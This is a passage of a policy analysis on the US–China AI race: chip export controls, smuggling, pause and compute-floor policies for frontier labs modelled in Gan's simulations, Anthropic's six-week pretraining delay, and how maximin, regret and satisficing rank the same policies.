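| October 2022 | Advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines need a license for China |
| October 2023 | New chip limits; the license requirement follows Chinese companies anywhere in the world |
| December 2024 | Limits on more chipmaking machines and many more Chinese companies |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule plans worldwide licensing; in May, the Trump administration says it will not enforce it |
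| April 2025 | A ban on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China to satisfy earlier rules; the government relents that summer |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips abroad to Chinese companies |

The 2023 rule was a response to Nvidia designing slower chips that fell just under the first limits. It changed the limits and made exporters give notice of some chips just below them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The Diffusion Rule would have gone much further. According to the firm's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it aimed to allow large chip clusters only for countries and companies that accept security safeguards.

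President Trump loosened the controls in December 2025 by allowing sales of the H200, which *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) calls Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters must screen their buyers, have an independent laboratory test the chips, and show that American customers have enough supply. The sales also face a 25% tariff and a 50% cap on volume, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift* by Introl, a data center contractor. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reports that the administration approved huge sales to Chinese companies. But Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

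Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. In May 2026, guidance from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, confirmed that a company headquartered in China needs a license wherever it is. The November rule extends this to data centers that serve such companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H200 chips. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

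Congress may go further in its annual defense bill. According to Faisal, three measures would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, require Commerce to mandate location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips, and press Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking machines. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Beijing had already condemned the plan in July (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

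### Less compute and more time

Controls can help by slowing the rival's research and giving the leader more time and something to bargain with. They can backfire by speeding up Chinese chipmaking, pushing Chinese labs to copy others' work or become more efficient, and making China afraid of being locked out for good.

The compute gap between the United States and China is wide on every estimate. Segal puts it at fivefold, Fist and colleagues put it at tenfold, and *The Myth of the AI Race* gives American companies about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%. These estimates measure slightly different things, so they are not evidence that the gap is growing. Chinese models trail American ones by much less, about seven months on average.

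Nobody knows how much of the compute gap comes from controls, because American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones anyway. Statements from Chinese labs are better evidence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot, another leading lab, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips abroad. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it suggests that renting those chips had made up for much of the compute lost to the controls.

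Smuggling also weakens the controls. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on December 3, 2026, that he believes smuggling is happening. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in June 2025, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. When Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centers, it got the impression that Megaspeed did not want some of the boxes examined. Huang said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

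Even a well-enforced control only gives the leader time, and the leader may not use it to improve safety. In Gan's full-speed race, the leader's program accounts for 67 percentage points of the 80% chance of catastrophe, and slowing the follower does little to reduce that part of the risk unless the leader also slows down.

### Bargaining power

In September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted companies. China responded in October with sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. The next month, both governments suspended their new measures for a year. So China was willing to give something up for relief from export controls. But the United States only regained access to minerals that China had just restricted, and it won no limit on AI.

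A president can bargain with controls only if he is free to lift them. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi when the two met in September 2026. An 18-month ban written into law would leave him less to offer and give China less reason to hope that the controls will disappear without a concession.

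### Chinese chips, copying and efficiency

Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have more reason to buy from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. In June 2025, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If so, smugglers may recently have supplied China with nearly as many AI chips as Huawei did.

Beijing was subsidizing a domestic chip industry long before 2022, but export controls on chips gave Chinese chipmakers customers who used to prefer Nvidia. This may be hard to undo. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again in 2025, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, Faisal reports, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Limits on chipmaking machines slow the move to Chinese chips, because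 Chinese factories need those machines to meet the extra demand.

DeepSeek is the usual example of a lab that responded to scarcity with efficiency. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips. Nvidia had slowed the connections between these chips to comply with the 2022 rules. DeepSeek's engineers found ways around this limit and published their methods. American labs could then use the same methods with far more compute, so such efficiency does not necessarily shrink the American lead.

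Copying mainly helps the country that is behind. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which is called distillation. Distillation takes relatively little compute, so even a lab with plenty of chips might use it, and the case doesn't prove that export controls cause copying. But a lab short of chips has more to gain from distillation.

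### Restricting chips or protecting methods

As described earlier, halving the diffusion of the leader's methods lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Gan finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to only 13.3 months. If the danger ends when the first country finishes, the longer pause made possible by slower growth lowers the chance of catastrophe from 29% to 24%, while slower diffusion lowers it to 18%.

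The two cuts are not equally large, so this result doesn't by itself show that a government should worry more about securing its labs than about restricting chips. Halving diffusion takes effect at once, while halving the growth of research capacity doesn't slow the follower on the first day and after a year leaves it with about 29% less capacity than it would otherwise have had. In a simpler version of the model, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, Gan finds that a 10% cut in that research and a 10% cut in diffusion each add about 0.6 months.

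A deeper cut in chips can beat the cut in diffusion. The second and fourth rows below are Gan's results, and the others apply the same formulas to a follower that loses compute immediately:

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months |
| Compute doubles every 12 months instead of every six | 13.3 months |
| Half the compute | 13.8 months |
| Half the diffusion | 14.9 months |
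| A quarter of the compute | 15.7 months |
| A tenth of the compute | 18.3 months |

Fist and colleagues estimate that tighter controls could produce a cut like the one in the last row. Limiting both compute and diffusion also delays a follower by more than the two separate delays added together. A follower with a quarter of the compute and half the diffusion needs about 20 months to catch up.

Gan does not model what either policy costs, whether it is feasible or how the rival might retaliate. This matters because chip controls could encourage copying and so increase diffusion. By Gan's formulas, a rise in diffusion of about a quarter would cancel the benefit of halving the follower's compute growth. A government that tightens chip controls while leaving its labs easy to steal from could end up with no more time than before.

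Chips matter more during a long mutual pause, when growing compute helps a cheat catch up. If diffusion were halved, the agreement in Gan's main example would last until about month 23 instead of month 18.9. If the follower's compute grew half as fast, the agreement would last until about month 27, when the planned restart is too close for a breakout to succeed. Controls that seem weak in a race can therefore be useful under an agreement, if China will sign one that leaves them in place.

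### Supporters and critics

Some supporters of chip export controls want to win the AI race, while others want to rein in AI development. Senator Elizabeth Warren backs all three measures in the defense bill, and her opening statement in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also calls for reining in AI development. Scott, who says the country must not lose the race, wants the same controls. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) argues that Washington cannot claim to want to win while protecting loopholes for China.

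The best argument for export controls is that the United States is furthest ahead in chips, and that a government can lift a mistaken ban later but can't recall chips once they are sold. Controls also limit what China can do with a stolen or copied model, since serving it to millions of users takes compute. If Congress requires location tracking for chips, the same technology could later help inspectors count them under an agreement.

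The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025, argues that export controls have cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, led China to restrict critical minerals, and blocked international work on AI safety. It adds that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and focus on civilian uses. It cites DeepSeek and Huawei to show how hard it is to stop Chinese companies from keeping up. On this account, the United States has given up a lot for a lead of a few months, and has made China less willing to cooperate on the dangers they share.

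Parts of this case now look weaker. The two governments agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel in 2026 while most of the controls remained in place, so controls do not rule out cooperation on safety. China's mineral restrictions of April 2025 also came days after a large increase in American tariffs, so chip controls were not the only cause. DeepSeek's success is harder to interpret. The Cairo Review itself quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who thought DeepSeek might have become a closer competitor if it had had unlimited compute. A seven-month gap could mean that the controls failed, or that they kept the gap from shrinking to, say, three months.

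### Controls in four races

Controls are a structure-dependent policy:

| Race | Effect of controls | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Short and decisive | A small benefit | The rival makes up the loss by copying |
| Long and economic | A benefit at first, harm later | China cannot expand its own chipmaking |
| Near-equals seeking an agreement | A benefit | The rival has too little left to gain from the agreement |
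| The country falling behind may attack | Harm | The leader was more likely to attack |

#### A short, decisive race

If the race will be over in 18 months and a small lead decides it, new controls have little time to work. China keeps the chips it already has. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by the leader carries a 29% risk, and halving the follower's compute growth lowers that only to 28%. Most of the benefit comes from controls that began years earlier.

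If superintelligence is reachable, catching up is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would still tighten controls as far as Washington can enforce them. That advice makes sense if every month gained matters and the leader uses it for safety. The benefit disappears if the rival can copy enough to make up for the missing chips.

#### A long economic race

If a contest over markets lasts a decade or more, controls might help at first and hurt later. Suppose they halve China's compute today but make its chip industry grow faster, so that its compute doubles every 10 months instead of every 12. After five years, China would have as much compute as it would have had without controls, and from then on it would have more. If its compute doubled every 11 months, catching up would take 11 years. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the length of the race matters as much as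 the size of the cut.

The argument for restricting chipmaking machines, even if the United States sells chips, is that China would be unable to expand its chipmaking, so the later harm would not occur. *The Myth of the AI Race* also describes a danger in selling chips during a long race: Chinese companies could use them to spread cheaper AI around the world and build it into machines, factories and infrastructure. Chip controls therefore help only if access to American chips would help China's AI companies more than the lack of it would help China's chipmakers.

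#### Near-equal rivals seeking an agreement

Near-equal rivals have little time to respond to cheating, so a policy that lengthens the catch-up time can help them reach an agreement. A follower that is six months behind, has half the leader's compute and relies on its own research could catch up too soon for an agreement to start. If controls cut its compute to a quarter of the leader's, it would need eight months to catch up instead of six. An agreement could then start, though it would last only about three months. If monitoring cost half as much, the same cut in compute would extend an agreement from about 11 months to 17.

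But the cut may also make the follower less interested in the agreement. Gan's game assumes that each country gets half of the control over the outcome, whether they race or both pause. If the leader's share rises to 55%, the follower gains less from the agreement and is more tempted to break it, so the required catch-up time rises from 6.89 to 8.94 months. In the example where the follower has a quarter of the leader's compute, the agreement can't start if the leader's share is above about 53%. Controls that give the leader a slightly better chance of winning could therefore undo what they achieve by slowing the follower.

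This also makes chips awkward to bargain with. If the United States lifted the controls to persuade China to sign the agreement, and China's compute went back up to half the American level, the catch-up time would fall to six months and the agreement would no longer work. Washington would do better to offer something else, or to sell chips only into data centers that inspectors can monitor.

#### A race in which the country falling behind may attack

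Controls do the most damage if they convince China that it will fall permanently behind, since that belief is one of the main reasons for a preventive attack. The Cairo Review warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI with chips made there. Controls could also leave China with less to lose from such a move, since they already deny it the best TSMC chips, which it would otherwise lose in a war.

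A familiar precedent is the American oil embargo on Japan in the summer of 1941, a few months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Japan was using up its oil reserves, so its leaders thought they had to fight soon or not at all. Chip controls create less of a deadline, because China can keep using the chips it has and can make or smuggle more. Ending smuggling and remote access to chips would make the controls more effective, but it would also put China under more time pressure, so better enforcement could be more dangerous in this race.

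Burdette and Demelash's study suggests that the leader is more likely to attack than its rival. If so, export controls could instead reduce the risk of an attack, because they would give the United States a way to protect its lead without using force.

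## Can slowing one's own labs raise the global risk?

Export controls give the leader time, but this makes the race safer only if the leader then slows down. A government can slow its own labs without any other country's consent, but a rival with a dangerous program could catch up in the meantime.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes four rules that Washington could impose:

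- *A temporary pause.* Companies stop improving their most capable models. In the simplest version, they use all their compute to serve customers.
- *Compute floors.* Companies give minimum shares of their compute to customers and to safety research, such as 70% and 25%, and capability research gets the rest. They must publish the safety work, so anyone who used it to hide capability research would be helping competitors.
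- *A lag on research models.* Companies may do AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- *A risk ceiling.* Outside assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company must keep it below a limit such as 1% a month.

The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run ceiling would be the best of the four, because it slows companies only when doing so reduces the risk, but in Gan's simulations it is the worst once a rival is racing.

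### Ten policies against a racing rival

Gan tests versions of all four rules against a follower that never chooses to slow down. The middle column shows how much of the risk in the first column comes from the follower's program.

| Policy of the leader | Catastrophe if danger ends when the first country finishes | Part from the follower | Catastrophe if danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|---|
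| Full speed | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety work | 29% | 10 points | 94% |
| Compute floors, 5% for research | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| Compute floors, 0.85% for research | 67% | 64 points | 67% |
| Fixed 2.5% research share | 57% | 33 points | 83% |
| Fixed 0.85% research share | 72% | 59 points | 72% |
| Safety floor | 57% | 16 points | 99% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 18 points | 96% |
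| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47 points | 99% |
| Lag on research models | 87% | 36 points | 97% |

The leader's total compute quadruples during the pause with safety work, so by Gan's formulas it finishes only about five months later than at full speed. The follower therefore gets little extra time at high capability, even though it draws level just as the pause ends. If the leader instead uses all its compute to serve customers during the pause, it learns about safety at only half the usual speed, and the follower overtakes it.

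**Compute floors.** Both versions give 25% of compute to safety. With 5% for capability research, the leader finishes in month 33 instead of month 18. The leader needs at least 0.85% for capability research to stay ahead to the end, and at that share it finishes in month 47, just as the follower draws level. The first and last columns are equal in this row because neither program runs after the first finish. The slower race also gives the follower more time for its own safety research, which helps if the danger lasts until both finish.

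**Fixed research shares** also limit capability research, but keep safety at the usual 5% of compute. A share of 2.5% is about the best the leader can do without more safety research. The compute floors with 5% for research do better, and Gan attributes this to their larger safety share.

A **safety floor** raises safety work to 25% of compute by taking compute from customers, without slowing the leader. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines this approach in a case with no rival. If most of the extra safety work comes early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received before the leader finished. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. But the simulations start with customers getting 45% of compute. One frontier lab's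 2026 accounts show at least 73% of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, so a lab like that could take much less from them.

### Why the ceiling and the lag backfire

The ceiling and the lag slow the leader mainly near the end. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) sets the ceiling at a combined risk of nearly 5% a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. A leader at full speed would not reach the ceiling until month 13. It then has to slow down so much that it needs another 17 months to finish, with the risk at the limit throughout. Gan's lag makes researchers use models from 21 months earlier, which holds them back most when models are improving fastest. The AI Futures Project's example uses a lag of only nine months, which would probably do less harm.

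With no rival, the ceiling lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the lag lowers it to 68%. With a rival, dividing the chance that both programs avoid catastrophe by the chance that the leader's does gives the chance that the follower's does. At full speed, both programs avoid catastrophe 20% of the time and the leader's does 25% of the time, so the follower's does 80% of the time. Under the ceiling, the first two figures are 3% and 35%, so the follower's program avoids catastrophe less than 10% of the time. The ceiling therefore lowers the risk from the leader's program by 10 points but raises the risk from the follower's program from 20% to more than 90%. The lag raises the follower's risk to about 60%.

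Slowing the leader's labs can raise the global risk because the follower then has about 30 months to advance before the leader finishes, instead of 18. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, the follower's program runs to the end whatever the leader does. A late finish by the leader then adds much less risk, and none of the policies does worse than full speed. The claim that slowing one's own labs raises the global risk therefore assumes that the winner can end the danger from its rival's program. Even if it can, seven of the nine alternatives to full speed lower the risk.

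### The case for slowing down late

The AI Futures Project argues that late delay is the most valuable kind, because the risk is highest then and more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan tests this idea without a rival by changing how productive safety research is. Each rule delays the leader by up to a year. The chances of catastrophe are:

| Safety research | Risk ceiling | Compute floors |
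|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 65% | 16% |
| A quarter as productive | More than 99% | 60% |
| Becomes three times as productive as AI improves | 10% | 12% |
| Becomes more productive as total compute grows | 1% | 4% |

The AI Futures Project could therefore be right about timing if better AI makes safety research much more productive. If safety research is weak, the ceiling is worse than full speed because the leader spends so long at a dangerous level. The table also leaves out the follower. Better safety methods in American labs would make a Chinese program safer only if Chinese labs adopted them, so the ceiling could still fail against a racing rival.

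The length of the race also affects when to pause. If a full-speed leader needs 36 months to finish instead of 18, its best pause with safety work starts in month 15 rather than immediately. That pause also achieves less, leaving a 49% chance of catastrophe if the danger ends when the first racer finishes.

The AI Futures Project has several answers to the worry that China would win. One is that a slower American frontier gives Chinese companies less to copy. Gan's simulations already include this effect, since the follower learns less from a leader that is closer to it, and the risk under the ceiling is still 97%. Another answer is that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it, which is stronger because the rules in Gan's table don't respond to the follower's progress. But under the ceiling, the follower at one point comes within six weeks of being able to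 catch up with a halted leader, so Washington would have to notice and act quickly. A third answer is that China might choose to slow down too, unlike the follower in the simulations.

### Competition between labs at home

A government that wants to slow its labs has to deal with the competition among them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. They finish in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than under the common rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed, and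 in the model it does not slow the race.

The best common rule for a country's labs can be bad for the country if there is a foreign rival. The rule allows only 0.06% of compute for capability research. It leaves a 6% chance of catastrophe if there is no foreign rival, but a rival would overtake the labs after about 14 months.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that cutting labs' resources can also backfire. In the paper's model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, they put more of it into speed. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off.

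More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk when there are fewer firms than that critical number and raise it when there are more. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, explains that when there are few firms, each can use the extra resources to spend more on safety too. A limit on total compute could therefore increase the danger in a country with only a few leading labs. Compute floors seem less likely to do this, since they also set a minimum for safety. The model gives more reason for hope about restraint by one competitor than Gan's simulations do, because if a firm can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down as well.

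In *To regulate or not*, the case for regulation depends on how long the race lasts. Suppose developers who skip safety procedures move 1.5 times as fast but risk losing everything in a disaster. In a short race, the final prize matters far more than income along the way. If everyone skips the procedures, each developer's average return is 1.5 times its chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 1 if everyone follows them. The group therefore does better by following the procedures once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%.

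A developer who skips safety procedures against a careful rival takes the whole prize, so unsafe development remains common until the risk reaches about 78%. Regulation helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Below that range, it holds back innovation that would benefit the group, and above it, developers are careful without regulation. In a long race, income earned along the way matters more, and developers may be more cautious than is good for them.

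These results include only the developers' own gains and losses. A disaster that also hurt bystanders would justify regulation at a lower level of risk. The rules in this model also apply to every developer, so we can infer little from the results about a country that slows down alone.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. No incident prompted the delay. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more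 than 100 technical employees to safety-related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors. This is a very short version of the lag on research models.

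A six-week delay at one company probably postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because its competitors keep going. Even if a whole country paused capability research for six weeks at the start of Gan's scenario, it would finish only about 17 days later, because its compute would keep growing.

A delay this short is also unlikely to let China catch up, so it carries little of the danger that Gan sees in the ceiling and the lag. Its main benefit may come from better security, which could preserve months of the American lead if it stops a rival from stealing the next model.

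## How do maximin, regret and satisficing rank the same policies?

None of Gan's ten policies for the leader is best in both races. If the danger ends when the first country finishes (the first-finish race), the 12-month pause with safety work leaves the lowest risk of catastrophe, 29%. If the danger lasts until both countries finish (the both-finish race), the same pause leaves a 94% risk, and the best policy is the compute floors with 0.85% for capability research, which leaves 67%. A government that doesn't know which race it is in needs a rule for choosing a policy.

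Gan presents the percentages as illustrations and rounds them to whole numbers. This makes them more useful for comparing rules than for choosing a policy, and a one-point gap between two policies means very little.

### The rules as formulas

Let *p*(*i*, *j*) be the percentage risk of catastrophe under policy *i* in race *j*. A policy's worst result is its highest value of *p*.

- *Equal weights*: average *p*(*i*, *j*) over the races and choose the policy with the lowest average.
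- *Maximin*: find the highest *p*(*i*, *j*) for each policy and choose the policy for which it is lowest. The name comes from scores in which high is good, such as the chance of survival, where the rule maximizes the minimum.
- *Minimax regret*: calculate the regret *r*(*i*, *j*) = *p*(*i*, *j*) − min *p*(*k*, *j*), where the minimum is the lowest risk that any policy *k* achieves in race *j*. Choose the policy whose highest regret is lowest.
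- *Satisficing*: set a threshold *t*, count the races in which *p*(*i*, *j*) is at most *t*, and choose the policy with the highest count.

Equal weighting goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. The statistician Abraham Wald, who developed a general theory of decisions in work including *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949), adapted maximin from John von Neumann's game theory. According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, Wald treated uncertainty as an opponent who always does the decision-maker the most harm. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) traces regret to Leonard Savage in 1951 and satisficing to Herbert Simon in 1956.

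These are the results for Gan's ten policies:

| Policy | First-finish race | Both-finish race | Average | Regret in each race | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80 | 99 | 89.5 | 51 and 32 | 51 |
| 12-month pause with safety work | 29 | 94 | 61.5 | 0 and 27 | 27 |
| Compute floors, 5% for research | 41 | 86 | 63.5 | 12 and 19 | 19 |
| Compute floors, 0.85% for research | 67 | 67 | 67 | 38 and 0 | 38 |
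| Fixed 2.5% research share | 57 | 83 | 70 | 28 and 16 | 28 |
| Fixed 0.85% research share | 72 | 72 | 72 | 43 and 5 | 43 |
| Safety floor | 57 | 99 | 78 | 28 and 32 | 32 |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71 | 96 | 83.5 | 42 and 29 | 42 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97 | 99 | 98 | 68 and 32 | 68 |
| Lag on research models | 87 | 97 | 92 | 58 and 30 | 58 |

Equal weights favor the pause, as the first section noted, with an average of 61.5. The 5% floors are close behind at 63.5.

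Maximin favors the 0.85% floors. No policy does worse in the first-finish race than in the both-finish race, so the both-finish column gives each policy's worst result. The floors have the lowest number in that column, 67, and the next lowest is 72.

Minimax regret favors the 5% floors because their largest regret is 19 points, compared with 27 for the pause and 38 for the 0.85% floors. In the first-finish race, the 5% floors leave 41% and the pause, which is the best policy there, leaves 29%, so the regret of the 5% floors is 12 points. In the other race, they leave 86% and the 0.85% floors, which are the best policy there, leave 67%, so their regret is 19 points. The pause's 27 points also come from that race, while the 0.85% floors' 38 points come from the first-finish race.

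The 5% floors are a compromise, but whatever the weights on the two races, either the pause or the 0.85% floors has the lowest average in this table. Even where those two tie, with about 42% of the weight on the first-finish race, the average for the 5% floors is a third of a point higher, a gap smaller than the rounding error. An official willing to assign any probabilities to the two races would therefore have little reason to prefer the 5% floors.

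Another classic rule, from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, averages each policy's best and worst results, and gives more weight to the best result the more optimistic the decision-maker is. In this table it gives the same answers as weighting the races. It ranks the pause first for an optimist and the 0.85% floors first for a pessimist.

### How the threshold changes the answer

Satisficing can favor either of those two policies, depending on the threshold:

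| Highest acceptable risk | Policies that pass in both races | Satisficing choice |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | None | The pause, which passes in one race |
| 50% | None | A tie between the pause and the 5% floors, which pass in one race each |
| 70% | The 0.85% floors | The 0.85% floors |
| 90% | Both compute floors and both fixed shares | A tie among those four |

Under satisficing, an official who accepts at most a 35% risk chooses the pause, which leaves a 94% risk in the both-finish race, while a colleague who accepts up to 70% chooses a policy that never leaves more than 67%. This happens because satisficing counts only whether a policy meets the threshold, not how far it misses. The 0.85% floors miss the 35% threshold in both races, so they get no credit for coming closer to it than the pause does in the both-finish race.

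The official could avoid this by refusing any policy that fails in either race, but at a threshold of 35% or 50% that would rule out all ten policies. Counting passes is only one version of the rule, and every version needs someone to set the threshold. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) compares several versions.

### Two weaknesses of regret

#### Dependence on the other options

A policy's regret depends on what else is in the table. Suppose a government rules out both 0.85% policies because they would nearly stop capability research. The lowest risk in the both-finish race rises from 67% to 83%, and the largest regrets become:

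- 12-month pause: 94 − 83 = 11
- 5% floors: 41 − 29 = 12

The choice switches from the floors to the pause, although neither has changed. An 11-to-12 result is within rounding error, so this switch may not be real. But if the government also rules out the fixed 2.5% share, the figures are 8 for the pause and 12 for the floors, a gap too large to be rounding error.

A supporter of minimax regret could reply that people should not regret missing something they could never have done. That is a good reason to leave out impossible policies. But because regret depends on which policies are compared, an agency could change the recommendation by adding a policy that nobody intends to adopt, or by leaving one out.

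One remedy is to compare each policy with the best possible policy for that race, even if that policy is not on the list. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) come close to this for climate policy in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They find the best policy for each of 100 models of the climate and the economy, then measure regret against those results.

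Testing Gan's ten policies is not a search of that kind, and a leader could probably achieve a risk below 67% in the both-finish race. If the true minimum were 50%, every regret in that column would rise by 17 points. The fixed 2.5% share would then be the minimax regret choice, with a largest regret of 33 points against 36 for the 5% floors.

#### Dependence on the scale

Regret also changes if an analyst compares chances of survival by division instead of subtraction. The ratio is the best policy's chance of survival in a race divided by the chosen policy's chance:

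| Policy | Chance of survival in each race | Ratio in each race | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month pause | 71% and 6% | 1.00 and 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 5% floors | 59% and 14% | 1.20 and 2.36 | 2.36 |
| 0.85% floors | 33% and 33% | 2.15 and 1.00 | 2.15 |
| Fixed 2.5% research share | 43% and 17% | 1.65 and 1.94 | 1.94 |

The fixed 2.5% share now has the smallest worst ratio of all ten policies, though it wins under none of the other rules. Small differences between low chances of survival matter much more when policies are compared by ratio. In the both-finish race, the fixed share beats the 5% floors by only three points, 17% to 14%, but this outweighs its 16-point disadvantage in the other race.

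The survival ratio is a natural measure for Gan's model, which adds up danger month by month as a cumulative hazard, *H* = −ln(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of catastrophe. The difference between two policies' hazards is the logarithm of their survival ratio, so measuring regret in cumulative hazard also favors the fixed 2.5% share.

Subtraction still seems better here. People presumably care about the chance of surviving, and going from 6% to 12% adds far less to that chance than going from 40% to 80%, though both double it. But an analyst has to justify that choice, because the regret rule doesn't specify a scale. Maximin doesn't have this problem, because changing the scale leaves the order of the results the same. Satisficing doesn't either, as long as the threshold is converted to the new scale.

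### No rule satisfies every reasonable condition

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied rules like these by asking which general conditions each one meets. Three conditions matter most for Gan's table:

| Condition | Equal weights | Maximin | Minimax regret | Satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a policy never reorders the others | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Splitting one race into two identical ones changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | No |
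| A policy that is never worse and sometimes better ranks higher | Yes | No | No | No |

Equal weights fail the second condition. If an analyst lists the both-finish race twice, the pause averages (29 + 94 + 94) / 3 = 72.3, and the 0.85% floors win with 67. An analyst could do this by accident, because it is often unclear what counts as one race. The both-finish race could reasonably be split in two, depending on whether the follower adopts the leader's safety methods.

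Maximin compares policies only by their worst cases, so it can rank policies equally even when one is clearly better in another race. Full speed, the safety floor and the risk ceiling all leave a 99% risk in the both-finish race, so maximin ranks them equally. In the first-finish race, the risk is 80% under full speed, 57% under the safety floor and 97% under the risk ceiling. A government limited to those three policies would have an obvious reason to choose the safety floor.

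Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule meets all three conditions, given two further assumptions. The first is that if policies A and B are equally good, and B and C are equally good, then A and C are equally good. The second is that two policies are equally good if they differ only in that the results in two races are swapped, and neither race is more likely than the other.

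The proof needs only three policies. High scores are good here:

| Policy | Race 1 | Race 2a | Race 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

1. Before anyone splits race 2, A scores 2 and 1, while B scores 1 and 2. They are equally good.
2. Splitting race 2 into 2a and 2b changes nothing, so A and B are still equal.
3. B and C have the same scores with races 1 and 2b swapped, so B and C are equal.
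4. Therefore A and C are equal. But C is never worse than A and is better in race 2a, so C should rank higher.

Gustafsson uses this result to defend equal weights against critics who reject them because they depend on how people divide up the possibilities. Every rule that meets the other conditions also depends on that division. The result doesn't determine how to divide the possibilities. Gustafsson suggests treating two as different only if some possible action would turn out differently in them, and admits that this would probably produce an enormous number of possibilities.

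### How often the rules disagree

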